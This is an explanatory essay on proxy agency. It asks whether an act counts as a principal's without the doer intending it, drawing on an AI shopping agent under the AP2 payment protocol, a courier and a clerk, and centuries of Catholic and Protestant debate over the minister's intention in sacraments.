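# Whether an act can be done on someone's behalf without the doer intending it

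## What does it mean for an act to count as someone else's?

When a landlord sells a house through an estate agent, or a company announces its results through a spokesperson, law and ordinary speech treat the sale as the landlord's and the announcement as the company's. Philosophers call this proxy agency. In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) describes it as occurring when something one party does counts, under the right conditions, as something another party has done. For example, when the Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it. The doer is whoever or whatever physically performs the act, and the principal is the one for whom the doer acts or claims to act. Philosophers have long asked what the doer must intend, if anything, for the act to count as the principal's, and the question has become practical again now that software can make purchases.

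### Three cases

A clerk in a company's purchasing office signs an order for two hundred chairs. She knows what the form is and that the company will pay, and signing such forms is part of her job.

A courier carries a sealed envelope across town. It contains a written offer to buy a house. The courier, if he thinks about the contents at all, assumes he is carrying an invoice. The owner of the house reads the offer and accepts it.

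A woman tells a shopping program at bedtime to buy a certain pair of running shoes if the price falls below $100. At three in the morning, while she is asleep, the price falls below $100 and the program buys the shoes with her card. The program is an AI agent, an AI system that takes steps to carry out a task, and the payments industry is already building for such purchases. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard that Google announced in 2025 and has since contributed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login and payment. It covers sales with no human present. A signed digital record sets out the user's limits (budget, goods, means of payment) beforehand, and a second record then captures the authorisation for one particular purchase.

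The clerk understands everything that matters about her act, while the courier understands only that he is delivering an envelope. People dispute whether the program understands or means anything.

### Did it take effect, whose act is it, and who answers for it?

Validity concerns whether the act took effect at all, for example whether there is now an order, an offer or a sale. Attribution concerns whose act it was, and accountability concerns who has to answer for it, whether by taking blame, putting things right or paying. In the clerk's case, the order is valid, it is the company's order, and the company owes the money. The three questions need separate answers when something goes wrong, but they are easy to treat as one because most dealings are like the clerk's.

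An act can be done on someone's behalf without being valid. An estate agent might follow a client's written instructions exactly and sign a contract to sell a house that the client turns out not to own. As Garcia-Godinez (2026) points out in *Proxy Responsibility*, a principal can authorise only what the principal has the standing to do, so this client had no power of sale to give the agent. The agent clearly signed on the client's behalf, and the buyer may well have someone to sue, but the house has not changed hands. An act can also be valid even if it is done badly or in bad conscience, as when a clerk signs a company's order for chairs while hoping the company goes bankrupt.

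Garcia-Godinez illustrates attribution with the example of a spokesperson. If she announces what her company has authorised, the announcement is the company's. If she ignores its instructions, the announcement is hers, even though she made it in the company's name and reporters may have noticed no difference. In an intermediate case, the company tells her to announce a new policy but leaves the wording to her, and she uses insulting language. The company did announce the policy, but it may not have announced it in those words. How much of an act belongs to the principal can therefore depend on how much detail one uses to describe it.

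People can be held accountable for acts that were not theirs, so having to pay for an act is weak evidence that the act was one's own. A dog's owner pays for the damage the dog does, but nobody concludes that the dog was acting for its owner. Garcia-Godinez adds the examples of an employer who pays for an employee's negligence and a company that is liable for supervising its spokesperson badly, even when the announcement was hers alone. A company orders chairs when its clerk signs the order, but if she drops a box on a visitor's foot, that act is hers, even though the company may have to pay for the injury.

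Someone can also be to blame for an act without having to pay for it. If a seller and an estate agent both know that a house is defective and sell it anyway, Garcia-Godinez considers both to blame, but the duty to compensate the buyer falls on the seller as long as the agent acted within their authority.

Designers of payment systems for AI agents face the same problem. AP2's documentation lists three questions: how to verify that the user authorized a particular purchase, how a merchant can know that the request reflects what the user really wanted, and who is accountable if the purchase is fraudulent or wrong. The first two are mostly about attribution. For the third, the documentation names the user, the AI agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer among the candidates. Good records help more with the first two questions than with the third. Fortune's *Google can track exactly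 how your agent spends your money* (2026) notes that the protocol's records can show what information each participant received, but don't help a user whose AI agent has bought something the user did not approve. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes this gap as the difference between authorizing an agent to spend and authorizing it to judge.

### Intention under a description

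Whether the courier intended his act depends on how the act is described, because the same act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Elizabeth Anscombe made this point in *Intention* (1957), in a passage that the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* reprints. A man sawing a plank is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, yet sawing Smith's plank is not a separate act. Anscombe's test for whether an act is intentional is whether a certain kind of "Why?" applies to it, the kind that asks for the person's reason. It does not apply if the person can truthfully reply "I was not aware I was doing that".

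Donald Davidson built a general account of action on the same idea in papers from 1963 and 1971, which he later collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). In one example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, which can be described in four ways. His wanting the light on explains why he turned on the light, but not why he alerted the prowler, because he had no reason to do that.

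Davidson then asks what makes an event somebody's act, using the example of a man who spills his coffee. The man may spill it on purpose. He may tip out the cup on purpose, believing that it holds tea, and spilling the coffee is still his act because he was doing something intentionally, although he did not intend to spill coffee. If someone jogs his hand, the spill is not his act. Davidson's rule is that a person is the author of an event if he did it intentionally under at least one description. The rule is broad enough that an officer who presses a button to call for a cup of tea, and so fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, has sunk the *Bismarck*, though he would not have done so if a wave had thrown him against the button.

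Some philosophers count turning on the light and alerting the burglar as two separate acts. Alvin Goldman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents alongside Davidson's, held that the first act *generates* the second, which can be unintentional. This disagreement matters little for acting on another's behalf, because both philosophers trace every unintentional act back to an intentional one.

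The courier intended to hand over an envelope. Handing it over was also delivering an offer for a house, so by Davidson's rule he delivered the offer, though not intentionally under that description, because he did not know he was delivering one. But he did not *make* the offer. The buyer who wrote the letter made it, even though she was at home when he delivered it.

Davidson's account was not designed to explain how an act becomes the act of someone who was elsewhere, and it does so only partly. It lets us describe people as having done things that are consequences of their acts, which he calls, after Joel Feinberg, the accordion effect. Someone who moves a finger has also flicked the switch, lit the room and alerted the prowler. Similarly, the offer arrived because the buyer wrote and sent a letter. The effect applies less clearly when the consequence depends on another person's free choice.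 Davidson imagines that Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford dead. He says that Jones certainly did not shoot Clifford, and that we may or may not want to say that Jones killed him. Causing someone to act is not enough to make that person's act one's own. There must be some other connection between them, such as authority, meaning a power to do acts that count as the principal's. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what that connection is.

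If the program that placed the overnight order has no intentions, then on Davidson's rule it performs no acts, any more than a bat does when a boy hits a ball through a window. The purchase then seems to be the woman's, as the broken window is the boy's, because it followed from her instruction at bedtime. But a rule based only on intention and consequences would also make her the buyer of forty pairs of shoes if a fault in the program made it order that many. She would have bought them by accident, much as the officer sank the *Bismarck*. Most people would want to say that she authorised one pair, and consequences alone do not supply that limit.

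### Four things a doer might intend

"The doer must intend the act" could therefore mean several things. There are at least four objects that the intention might have:

1. The bodily movement: writing a name on a form, holding out an envelope. For a program the nearest equivalent is sending a message.
2. The act under the description that matters: ordering chairs, making an offer, baptising a child.
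3. Acting for this principal: ordering the chairs for the company, and not for herself or for some other firm.
4. The final effect: that the company gets its chairs, or that the house changes hands.

The clerk in the ordinary case intends all four, but she could lack any of the last three. If a colleague slips the order form under her pen and she takes it for a leaving card, she intends to write her name but not to order anything. If she has two employers and confuses them, she intends to order chairs, but for the wrong principal. If she dislikes the chairs and hopes they never arrive, she intends everything except the effect. Someone can also have a later intention without an earlier one. The courier intends the movement and, in a weak sense, intends to be working for the sender, but does not intend the act under its important description at all.

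Disputes about acting for others are largely about which of these the doer needs, and whether somebody else can supply the missing ones. The final effect is the easiest to leave to the principal. Garcia-Godinez observes that a company may have many reasons for announcing a policy, while the spokesperson's reason is simply that she has authority to announce it. He is stricter about the rest, holding that a proxy must be capable of intention and must intend the authorised act, so a mere instrument cannot be a proxy. Traditional Jewish law also distinguishes acting for someone from carrying things for them. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Agency, Law of*, a young child cannot be an agent, being "deficient in reason", but may carry money or goods as a messenger.

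The courier fits that second role. He can be ignorant of the offer because the buyer settled everything about it before she sealed the envelope and needed him only to carry it. The program is harder to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes intending to do something in the future from acting intentionally now, and the sleeping woman has only the first. AP2's designers rely heavily on that kind of intention. One of their stated principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", and the intent they want to verify is the user's. When the user has specified an exact model and a price limit, the program looks much like a courier. But Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AI agents that decide whether, when and how to buy, within rules the user has laid down. If the instruction is "find me something decent to run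 in", the woman has not settled which shoes to buy, from whom or at what price. Somebody or something has to settle these before there is a purchase, which a courier never has to do. The more the user leaves open, the more the program does the clerk's job, and it is uncertain whether the program has anything like the clerk's intentions.

Religious law and theology are useful here because their scholars spent centuries studying acts that one party performs in another's name. Christian theologians had to decide whether a child was baptised if the priest was wicked or distracted, or secretly did not mean it. Rabbis had to decide whom a person could send to carry out a legal act. They often had to say which intention was missing and whether its absence invalidated the act.

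## Must a minister be worthy, or intend the rite, for it to count?

A sacrament is a rite, such as baptism or the Eucharist, through which Christians believe that God gives grace, or unearned help. Most of the old disputes concerned baptism, in which the minister, the person performing the rite, washes someone with water and speaks a short formula in the name of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Christians baptise a person only once, so a church that takes in a convert from a rival group has to decide whether the first baptism counted. Bishops in Roman North Africa were arguing about this by the third century, mainly over the minister's standing and character. Theologians did not work out what he had to intend until much later.

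### Rebaptism and the Donatists

Cyprian, bishop of Carthage in the 250s, believed that heretics could not baptise anyone. According to the preface to *The Seventh Council of Carthage under Cyprian*, Stephen, the bishop of Rome, condemned an African council's decrees on the subject, and Cyprian responded by calling a larger council. The entry *Council of Carthage (AD 256)* lists 87 participants, who declared heretics' baptism invalid and required converts to receive a new one. The western church eventually adopted a different rule. The Council of Arles decided in 314 that clergy should only lay hands on converts who had already been baptised in the name of the Trinity, according to an editor's note on tak.la.

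By then a new schism had begun. During the persecution that the emperor Diocletian started in 303, some clergy handed the scriptures over to the authorities. Other Christians called them *traditores*, "handers-over". When Caecilian became bishop of Carthage in 311, his opponents objected that Felix of Aptunga, one of the bishops who had consecrated him, was a traditor, and they chose a rival bishop. Their church became known as Donatist after Donatus, one of its early leaders. Donatists held that a traditor could no longer validly baptise or ordain, and that anyone who sided with him shared his guilt. They therefore rebaptised Catholics who joined them.

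Petilian, a Donatist bishop, defended this practice in a letter that Augustine, the Catholic bishop of Hippo, later copied out and answered a few sentences at a time. Petilian wrote that Donatists look to "the conscience of the giver, to cleanse that of the recipient", and that someone who takes faith from a faithless man takes guilt instead. He argued that everything has a root, that a corrupt tree bears bad fruit, and that a spiritually dead man cannot give life to others. Petilian thought of the minister as the source of what he gives. If that is right, the minister's worthiness matters, because nobody can give what he does not have.

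### Augustine's reply

Augustine denied that the minister is the source. About two hundred years earlier, Tertullian, also writing in Carthage, had described how one person can act through another. He had to explain why John the Baptist predicted that Jesus would baptise people, when the Gospel of John reports that only his disciples did so. In the passage reprinted in Bible Hub's *Answer to the Objection that "The Lord did not Baptize"*, Tertullian writes that "one whose ministers do a thing is always said to do it", just as people say that the emperor issued an edict or the prefect cudgelled a man, though neither did it in person.

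Augustine's sermon *Tractate 5 (John 1:33)* bases a theory on the same Gospel verse. Jesus both baptised and did not baptise, because he kept the power of baptism for himself and gave his servants only the work of administering it ("He by power, they by ministry"). Augustine supports this by comparing John the Baptist with Judas. Paul had some of John's converts baptised again, but nobody repeated the baptisms that Judas gave, although John was by far the better man. Augustine's explanation is that John gave a baptism of his own, while Judas gave Christ's, so that "those whom Judas baptized, Christ baptized". (The New Testament does not mention anyone whom Judas baptised, so Augustine has no direct evidence for half of this comparison.) He also compares a bad minister to a stone channel, in which nothing grows but which still carries water to a garden.

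Some of his other arguments work even for a reader who doubts that account. One is that Petilian's rule makes every baptism uncertain, because nobody can see into a minister's conscience. In the passage Bible Hub titles *Ye Know that we have Often Wished to Bring Forward into Open*, Augustine asks what happens when the minister's guilt is hidden. Petilian had claimed that the giver's conscience cleanses the recipient, and a guilty conscience cannot do that even when nobody has noticed the guilt. A Donatist who accepts his claim therefore cannot answer that a hidden sin does no harm to a recipient who doesn't know about it.

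Petilian's rule would also make some baptisms better than others. Augustine observes in *Tractate 6 (John 1:32-33)* that good people differ in merit, so under this rule a saint's baptism would be worth more than an ordinary priest's. He thought this absurd. In *Of Baptism*, he applies the same reasoning to bad ministers and concludes that a worse man gives the same sacrament as a less bad one.

Augustine also argued from the Donatists' own conduct. Felicianus, one of their bishops, had left them for a breakaway group, baptised people there, and then returned, bringing those people with him. The Donatists accepted them all without rebaptising anyone. Augustine says in *On Baptism, Against the Donatists (Book I)* that this settles the whole dispute. It shows that the Donatists did not follow their own principle, but a stricter Donatist could have replied that they should have rebaptised the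 whole group, and Augustine knew of smaller Donatist sects that said so.

Augustine writes that baptism outside the Church is not rightly given, "but yet it is given". A convert from Donatism already has the sacrament, but must be reconciled with the Church before it begins to do him good. Augustine compares baptism to the mark that Roman soldiers bore. A deserter keeps the mark although he has no right to it, and the army does not mark him again when he returns. In *On Baptism, Against the Donatists (Book IV)*, Augustine says that people can receive baptism outside the Church, but not salvation.

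This answer about worthiness left open what happens when nobody means the rite seriously. Near the end of *Of Baptism*, Augustine considered baptisms that people give or receive deceitfully or in a play. He was inclined to accept a baptism from anyone, provided that the minister used the words of the gospel and the recipient received it honestly and with some faith. He was also sure that deceit within the Church did not undo the sacrament. But if the whole thing was a joke, with no believers present, he would not give a verdict and said he would ask the bishops to pray for a revelation.

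### Valid and licit

Catholic theologians later summed up the case against the Donatists in the phrase *ex opere operato*, "by the work done". Joseph Pohle's textbook explains that a sacrament produces grace because the work is performed, regardless of the merits of the minister or the recipient. Catholics do not hold, however, that every recipient benefits. *The Reciprocity between Faith and Sacraments in the Sacramental Economy* (2020), by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, states that Christ's saving power does not work automatically and that a person has to be open to it.

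Theologians also distinguish a sacrament that is only *valid* from one that is also *licit*, meaning that the minister acted lawfully in performing it. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas draws the same distinction without using these words in the third part of his *Summa Theologiae*, available in English at New Advent. He says that some things are essential to a sacrament, while others, including a good minister, are only fitting. A priest who baptises a child while in a state of serious sin commits a further sin by doing so, but the child is still baptised. Likewise, a suspended priest keeps the power to confer sacraments and loses only the permission to use it.

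Aquinas argues that a minister's goodness is fitting but not necessary, because the minister is an instrument, and an instrument acts by the power of whoever uses it. Any quality it has beyond what makes it an instrument does not change the effect. Water flows through a pipe whether the pipe is silver or lead, and a doctor's skill does not depend on whether his own body is healthy. For the same reason, Aquinas holds that even an unbeliever can confer a true sacrament.

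Protestants agreed that a bad minister did not spoil a sacrament, and many of them held that his intention did not matter either. The *Westminster Confession of Faith Chapter 27*, which an assembly of mostly English clergy drafted in 1646, denies that a sacrament's efficacy depends on the "piety or intention of him that doth administer it". It attributes that efficacy to the Holy Spirit and the "word of institution", not to any power in the sacraments themselves. The word of institution contains Christ's command to perform the rite and his promise of benefit to those who receive it worthily. If God acts directly to keep that promise, the sacrament's effect does not depend on the minister's intention or morals.

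### Why Catholic doctrine kept intention

The Westminster position can seem to follow naturally from Augustine's argument. If Christ baptises and the minister is only a channel, it is hard to see why the minister's intentions should matter when his morals do not. Aquinas raises this as the first objection in his article on the subject (question 64, article 8). The objection is that the minister works as an instrument, and that an action's success depends on the intention of the user, not of the instrument.

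He replies that this is true of an inanimate instrument. An axe needs no intention, because the workman's motion takes the place of one. A minister is an *animate instrument*. Someone else uses him, but he also moves himself, since he lifts the jug and speaks the words by his own will. He must therefore put his movements at the principal's service by intending to do what Christ and the Church do. On this account, the minister needs an intention because he could use his will for something else. The reply allows for instruments with no will, but whether a machine could be one is a separate question.

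Aquinas's main argument in the article is that when an action could serve several purposes and has to serve one of them, something must determine which. For example, people wash to get clean, to stay healthy, or to have fun. In baptism, he says, the intention of the person doing the washing determines the purpose, and the words "I baptize thee" express that intention.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the words and the setting together might settle what the act is, whatever the minister intends. Cardinal Ludovic Billot, a Jesuit theologian, considers the objection that the words alone are enough, in a chapter of his commentary on Aquinas that Mirus translates in *On the Intention Required in the Minister of the Sacraments*. Billot answers that the words are part of the sign, but that they work as a sacrament only if the minister's will connects them to what Christ instituted.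 He is right that the words are not enough, since an actor playing a priest speaks the same ones. It is less clear that the minister's will has to supply what is missing. The setting could do so, since the priest is in a church and the actor is on a stage, and a few Catholic theologians who followed the sixteenth-century writer Catharinus thought that outward seriousness in the right setting was enough. The argument about animate instruments is stronger here, because it gives a reason for looking at the minister's own will.

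Hervé answers a related objection, that if sacraments work by the work done, they should work whatever the minister wants, just as seed grows and fire burns a rope whatever the farmer or the fire-setter wants. He replies that seed and fire have their power in themselves, whereas a sacrament has its power only when someone performs it as Christ instituted it, so there is no "work done" unless the minister is doing that.

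### Hidden thoughts again

Requiring intention exposed Catholics to the argument that Augustine had used against Petilian, because an intention is as invisible as a conscience. Aquinas had already listed the objection that if the minister's intention is necessary, nobody can know whether they have received the sacrament. J. N., an early Protestant chaplain who wrote notes against Catholic doctrine, used this objection polemically. He wrote that Catholics believe that they need baptism for salvation and that there is no baptism if the priest did not intend one, so they "hang their salvation" on the will of a man who may be impious. The same doubt applies to the priest's ordination, which depended on somebody else's intention.

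Billot replies that we can judge a minister's intention from outside more reliably than his goodness. People who seem good often are not. But someone who performs a rite calmly and correctly nearly always intends to perform it, because withholding that intention takes deliberate effort and brings him no obvious advantage. So the faithful can have what he calls moral certainty about the minister's intention, the kind of certainty people ordinarily rely on in human affairs. He compares this to marriage, which requires real consent, yet married people do not worry that their spouse secretly withheld it.

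This is a reasonable answer to the worry about how often baptisms fail. But a particular baptism may still have failed, and Augustine objected to Petilian partly because no recipient could be certain. Catholics who use both arguments have to accept that a small uncertainty is tolerable even though it cannot be removed, while a large one is not.

Aquinas denies that the recipient depends on the minister's private thoughts. He holds that the minister acts in the person of the whole Church and that his words express the Church's intention, which is enough unless the minister or the recipient expresses the contrary. Read literally, this comes close to making the outward act sufficient, but Billot insists Aquinas meant only that the minister need not personally believe in the sacrament.

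### How little the minister has to intend

The Council of Trent, at which the Catholic Church replied to the Reformation, made the requirement binding in 1547. Canon 11 of its seventh session condemned anyone who denied that ministers must have "an intention at least of doing what the Church does". Hervé traces this wording to the theologian Praepositivus in the early thirteenth century. Carragher (2008), in *Intention of the Minister as Substantive Element of Baptism*, quotes a decree from a council before Trent that listed the intention as necessary for a sacrament, along with the *matter* (such as water) and the *form* (the spoken formula).

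The canon requires the minister to intend to do what the Church does, but he need not believe what the Church believes about it. Aquinas imagines a minister who thinks that baptism has no inward effect. He still knows that the Church means something by the rite, and he can intend to do the same thing even if he considers it worthless.

Billot applies the point to an extreme case. A man preparing for baptism is in sudden danger and asks a pagan to pour water on him and say the words, with the intention of giving him whatever Christian law prescribes. The pagan agrees. Billot holds that the pagan's intention is sufficient, even if he has no idea what baptism is for. William Marshner, in a paper that Mirus includes, explains that unbelief does little harm because not believing that something will happen is different from intending that it should not happen. Someone who thinks baptism does nothing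 will normally have no reason to try to stop it from working.

The pagan's case helps show what the doctrine requires a minister to intend. He must pour the water on purpose. He must also intend the pouring as the rite, but he can rely on other people's understanding of it and intend only "whatever Christians do when they do this". He does not need to intend the final effect, which he may not believe in. Mirus argues that the intention to act on behalf of Christ can be implicit, because someone who intends to do what Christians do thereby intends to do what Christ instituted. The pagan can therefore act for Christ without ever having thought of Christ as his principal.

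Children can meet the requirement too. Hervé repeats an old story that Athanasius, later a famous bishop, baptised other children in a game when he was a boy. The bishop of Alexandria investigated and decided that the baptisms should stand. Hervé says this was because the inquiry had shown a sincere intention to baptise, even though it was a game.

A wicked purpose does not invalidate the sacrament either, provided that it concerns something beyond the sacrament. Aquinas gives the examples of a priest who baptises a woman so that he can abuse her and a priest who consecrates the bread of the Eucharist for use in sorcery. Both sacraments are valid, because a sacrament does not depend on what the minister plans to do afterwards. The rite is void, however, if the minister is only mocking the sacrament and does not mean to confer it. Carragher relies on this distinction to deal with a baptism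 in jest. Baptising a man in order to murder him is therefore valid and baptising him for a laugh is not, because the murderer intends the man to be baptised, and may need him to be, while the joker has no such intention. This result can seem perverse.

A person can, however, mock a rite and still intend to perform it. Billot discusses a legend in which an actor is baptised on stage in a play making fun of Christians, and suddenly converts. He says that if the story is true and the baptism was valid, the people on stage must really have meant to give and receive what Christians do, although they thought it ridiculous. An audience may not be able to tell whether someone mocking a rite is actually performing it or only pretending to.

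### The distracted priest and the drunk one

A priest who has baptised hundreds of children may be thinking about his dinner while he pours the water. To deal with cases like this, theologians sorted intentions by how they relate to the act when the minister performs it, and Hervé lists four kinds.

| Intention | How it relates to the act | Example | Enough for validity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | The minister consciously wills the rite as he performs it | A priest attending to his words | Yes |
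| Virtual | He formed it earlier and it still guides what he does, though he is not thinking of it | A priest whose mind wanders | Yes |
| Habitual | He formed it earlier and never withdrew it, but it has no influence on what he is doing | A priest who is drunk or hypnotised | No |
| Interpretative | He never formed it, but would have done if he had been aware of what he was doing | A priest who never thought about the matter | No |

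Aquinas holds that a baptism counts even if the priest is distracted while performing it, because he intended to baptize when he set out. (Aquinas calls this intention "habitual", but he means what later writers call "virtual".) It would be unreasonable to ask for more, because people cannot fully control their attention. Aquinas remarks that trying hard to concentrate can itself make a person think about other things.

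A drunk priest, like the distracted man, may have set out with the right intention and never changed his mind. But the distracted man's earlier decision is still causing his behaviour, since he picks up the jug and speaks the formula because he came to baptise the child. If the drunk priest mumbles the same words out of habit, his earlier decision is no longer causing what he does, and Hervé says it is not a "human act". Billot observes that even a sleeping man can have an intention that he formed earlier and never revoked, and nobody would call him a valid minister. In an earlier work that Billot cites, Aquinas says that the work has to proceed from the intention, though the intention does not have to accompany it at every moment.

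Interpretative intention fails for a simpler reason, which is that it does not exist. A priest who would have meant to baptise somebody, had he thought of it, has not decided anything. What he would have meant is a fact about his character, and may be good evidence of what he would want.

### Ten hosts out of eleven

An intention can also fail because it is not directed at anything in particular. Hervé cites a case from the rules of the Roman Missal, the book of prayers and instructions for the Mass. If a priest has eleven hosts, or communion wafers, in front of him and intends to consecrate only ten, without deciding which ten, he consecrates none of them. He did not intend to consecrate any particular host, and nothing in the words or gestures picks out ten of the eleven.

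A miscount does not normally cause the same problem. If a priest means to consecrate the hosts in front of him and believes there are ten when there are eleven, he consecrates all eleven, because he intended to consecrate those hosts and only believed that there were ten. For the same reason, a priest who is mistaken about a child's name or sex still baptises the child. Hervé makes an exception for marriage. A man who means to marry Catherine but mistakenly exchanges vows with Agatha has not married Agatha, unless he was willing to marry whoever was there. A minister generally intends to baptise the person present, but the point of marriage is to marry a particular person.

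Conditions raise a similar difficulty about timing. A minister may say "if you are alive, I baptise you", because the condition is already true or false, and if it is true, his intention is complete. He cannot absolve someone of sins on condition that the sun rises tomorrow. Even though the sun will rise, his intention would not be complete until morning, after he has finished speaking. Hervé again exempts marriage, which he says follows the nature of a contract and can take effect when a future condition is met.

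All these rulings assume that only the minister can supply the missing detail. The Church may have wanted ten hosts consecrated, but it had no view about which ones, so the priest had to choose, and he did not.

### What the doer was entrusted with

Billot bases the requirement of intention on a general principle about acting for others. A minister must will what was entrusted to him, in the way and to the extent that it was entrusted. In Billot's first example, a master sends a servant to give money to a poor man. The servant only has to intend to hand the money over, because that is his whole task. The master's gift is still made even if the servant despises the poor man and wishes that the money would do him harm. In the second example, the master sends someone to make an agreement. If this person only pretends to agree, he has not done what he was sent to do.

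Aquinas had also used the almsgiving example, but to make a point about motives. He says that a servant's malice affects the errand as the servant's own action, but not as the action of the master who ordered it. Billot adds that the servant's attitude can be irrelevant because the master had already supplied the generosity and did not entrust it to the servant.

Billot's principle supports the Catholic position only if Christ entrusted ministers with sacraments as sacraments, not just with pouring water and speaking words. Billot bases this premise on biblical passages that call the apostles ministers of Christ and stewards of God's mysteries, but these passages do not clearly settle the matter. Someone could accept his principle and hold that Christ entrusted ministers with an outward rite and attached a promise to it. Baptising would then be more like handing over alms than making an agreement,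 and they could agree with the Westminster clergy that intention is irrelevant.

Outside religion, the principle handles many ordinary cases well. The buyer entrusted the courier only with delivering her envelope, so he needed to intend only that. The clerk who mistook an order form for a leaving card did not do her job, because her company had entrusted her with placing orders. A spokesperson who reads a prepared statement needs to intend little more than to read it on the company's behalf, while one who negotiates with a journalist over what the company will promise has to mean the promises. How much the doer needs to intend depends on how much the principal has settled in advance.

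In Billot's examples, though, the doer always has to intend something. Even the servant with the alms must intend to hand over the money, and Billot describes a minister as an agent with free will and mastery of himself. The principle covers how much a doer with a will must intend, but not whether a doer without one could deliver the alms.

Intending to perform a rite is also not enough if nobody has entrusted the doer with it. Christ gave the sacraments to human ministers, so Aquinas considers what would follow if angels performed a sacramental rite. He says that if good angels performed it, people should treat it as valid, because it would be evident that God wanted it done. If demons performed it, people should treat it as invalid, and Aquinas doesn't ask what the demons intended.

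Contracts are the hardest test of the principle, and Billot himself wants it to apply to them. He holds that any act that needs an intention to be valid needs a real, inward one, and he gives contracts, judges' sentences and the making of laws as examples. He admits that courts will uphold a contract on the strength of outward consent, but says they do so because they presume inward consent, and would declare the contract void if someone could prove that inward consent was missing.

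English and American courts usually don't treat contracts this way. They generally ask what a person's words and conduct would lead a reasonable person to believe, so a company could not escape an order for chairs by proving that its clerk had secretly not meant it. The supplier relied on the order and has a claim to protection. Billot's principle concerns what the doer owes to the principal, and in almsgiving that may be the only consideration, because the poor man gave nothing in exchange. When a third party has acted on what the doer appeared to mean, courts have a reason to treat the act as valid even though the doer did not do what she was entrusted to do.

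## Does a secret refusal to intend undo the act?

A priest baptises a baby in front of its family. He uses water, says the right words and behaves seriously, but he has privately resolved not to do what the Church does. The Council of Trent required ministers to intend "doing what the Church does", but its canon does not settle whether this priest has that intention. Catholic theologians debated such cases for about three hundred years.

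### Catharinus

Ambrosius Catharinus, an Italian Dominican who attended the Council as a theologian, wrote a treatise on the question in 1547, the year of the canon, and published it in Rome in 1552. *The Dogmatic Theology on the Intention of the Minister* (De Salvo, 1948) quotes its main passages. Catharinus agreed that a minister must intend to do what the Church does. When the Church baptises through a minister, he said, it uses water and adds its own form of words. He argued that a sane man who does this on purpose must therefore intend it, just as someone who deliberately washes a child must intend to wash him. He accepted the consequence that a minister who does everything correctly, while inwardly meaning it as mockery, still baptises.

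Later writers called this an *external* intention, meaning that the minister intends only to behave outwardly like someone performing the rite. A minister with an *internal* intention really intends to perform it. The names can mislead, because both intentions are in the minister's mind and differ only in what he intends to do. Catharinus's view was the most permissive that Catholic theologians defended, but it still required the minister to perform the rite freely and seriously, so a sleepwalker could not baptise.

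William Marshner, whose paper Mirus reprints, rejects the view that a secret refusal to intend does not undo the act, but he gives a good analogy for it. A footballer passes, runs and tackles for half a match, then tells his teammates that he was inwardly intending not to play. He played flawlessly and was not trying to lose. His teammates would be right to answer that he had played, whatever he was telling himself.

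Catharinus's followers added an argument from public office. Alphonsus Salmeron, a Spanish Jesuit, distinguished the Church's public intention, which the words "I baptise you" express, from the minister's private one. He thought a minister who privately scorns the rite sins but cannot invalidate the sacrament. Others compared the minister to a judge. Nobody takes a judge's sentence seriously if he pronounces it while drinking and joking, but if he follows the procedure with a grave face, the sentence stands even if he did not mean it.

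Catharinus's followers also made the practical argument that people receiving a sacrament cannot read the minister's mind. When bishops of the early Church investigated a doubtful baptism, they asked whether the minister had named the Trinity, used water and behaved seriously. According to Catharinus's followers, the bishops never asked whether he had secretly withheld his intention. De Salvo replies that the bishops presumed the intention from the conduct. That is possible, but the records would be the same if the bishops had thought the conduct was enough.

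### The case for an internal intention

Most theologians thought that a priest who secretly pretends to baptise is doing the same thing as an actor. Cardinal Billot, in the commentary that Mirus translates, writes that the only difference is that the actor pretends openly and the priest in secret. Both want to produce the appearance of a baptism without baptising. If the actor's performance is not a baptism, the priest's should not count as one just because he hides the pretence.

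Catharinus could answer that hiding the refusal matters. A theatre audience knows that the actors are not undertaking anything, while the baby's family relies on the priest. Many public acts depend on what people are entitled to understand from them, and Billot's comparison works only if baptism is not one of these acts.

Juan de Lugo, a seventeenth-century Jesuit, gave a reason for thinking that outward actions are not enough. In an example that De Salvo reports, a man buys a book for Peter, but he could go through the same motions to buy it for himself. De Lugo says the purchase is Peter's because the buyer also wills that the right to the book should go to Peter. In the same way, a minister has to will to speak and act in Christ's name and not his own.

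The example concerns only one thing a doer might intend, which is to act for a particular principal. In the bookshop, the buyer's intention alone may determine whom he is buying for. But if he told the bookseller that the book was for Peter, his words would identify the principal whatever he privately wanted. A baptism is more like this second purchase, because the Church's formula and the setting already show in whose name the priest is acting.

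Cardinal Franzelin, another Jesuit, argued that having a power is different from using it, so a priest does not act for Christ every time he combines the right words with the right materials. A priest who rehearses his first Mass with real bread and wine does not consecrate them. This example is better than the actor, since the man really is a priest and says the right words. Catharinus's followers could still reply that a rehearsal is visibly not a real Mass. Gaspare Juenin, a French follower, held that a priest who performed the ceremony at home, unasked and without meaning it, would not baptise anyone, but would if he did the same at a public gathering or at someone's request.

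The two sides also disagreed about what kind of errand a minister is on. Catharinus's followers compared him to a messenger, who does his job by doing outwardly what his superior asked. De Salvo answers that people sent on errands have three different roles:

- Someone who delivers a letter or money is a simple instrument and needs no intention.
- Someone who delivers a spoken message must intend to deliver it, and has done so once he has said the words.
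- Someone who exercises a power, such as a judge or a lawmaker, must intend to use that power.

De Salvo puts ministers in the last group. He is more lenient about deliveries than Billot, who expected even the servant carrying alms to intend to hand them over.

Several theologians argued from the wording of the councils. The Council of Florence, a century before Trent, required the minister's intention in addition to the matter and the form. Marshner argues that this requirement is redundant if correct performance is enough to establish the intention. But it would not be redundant on Catharinus's view, since it would still exclude ministers who are asleep, drunk or openly joking.

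Marshner's reply to his own football analogy is more persuasive. Football consists entirely of visible movements, so a man who makes them all has played. Catholics believe that a baptism also has an invisible effect, and someone can coherently perform the visible part while intending the invisible effect not to happen.

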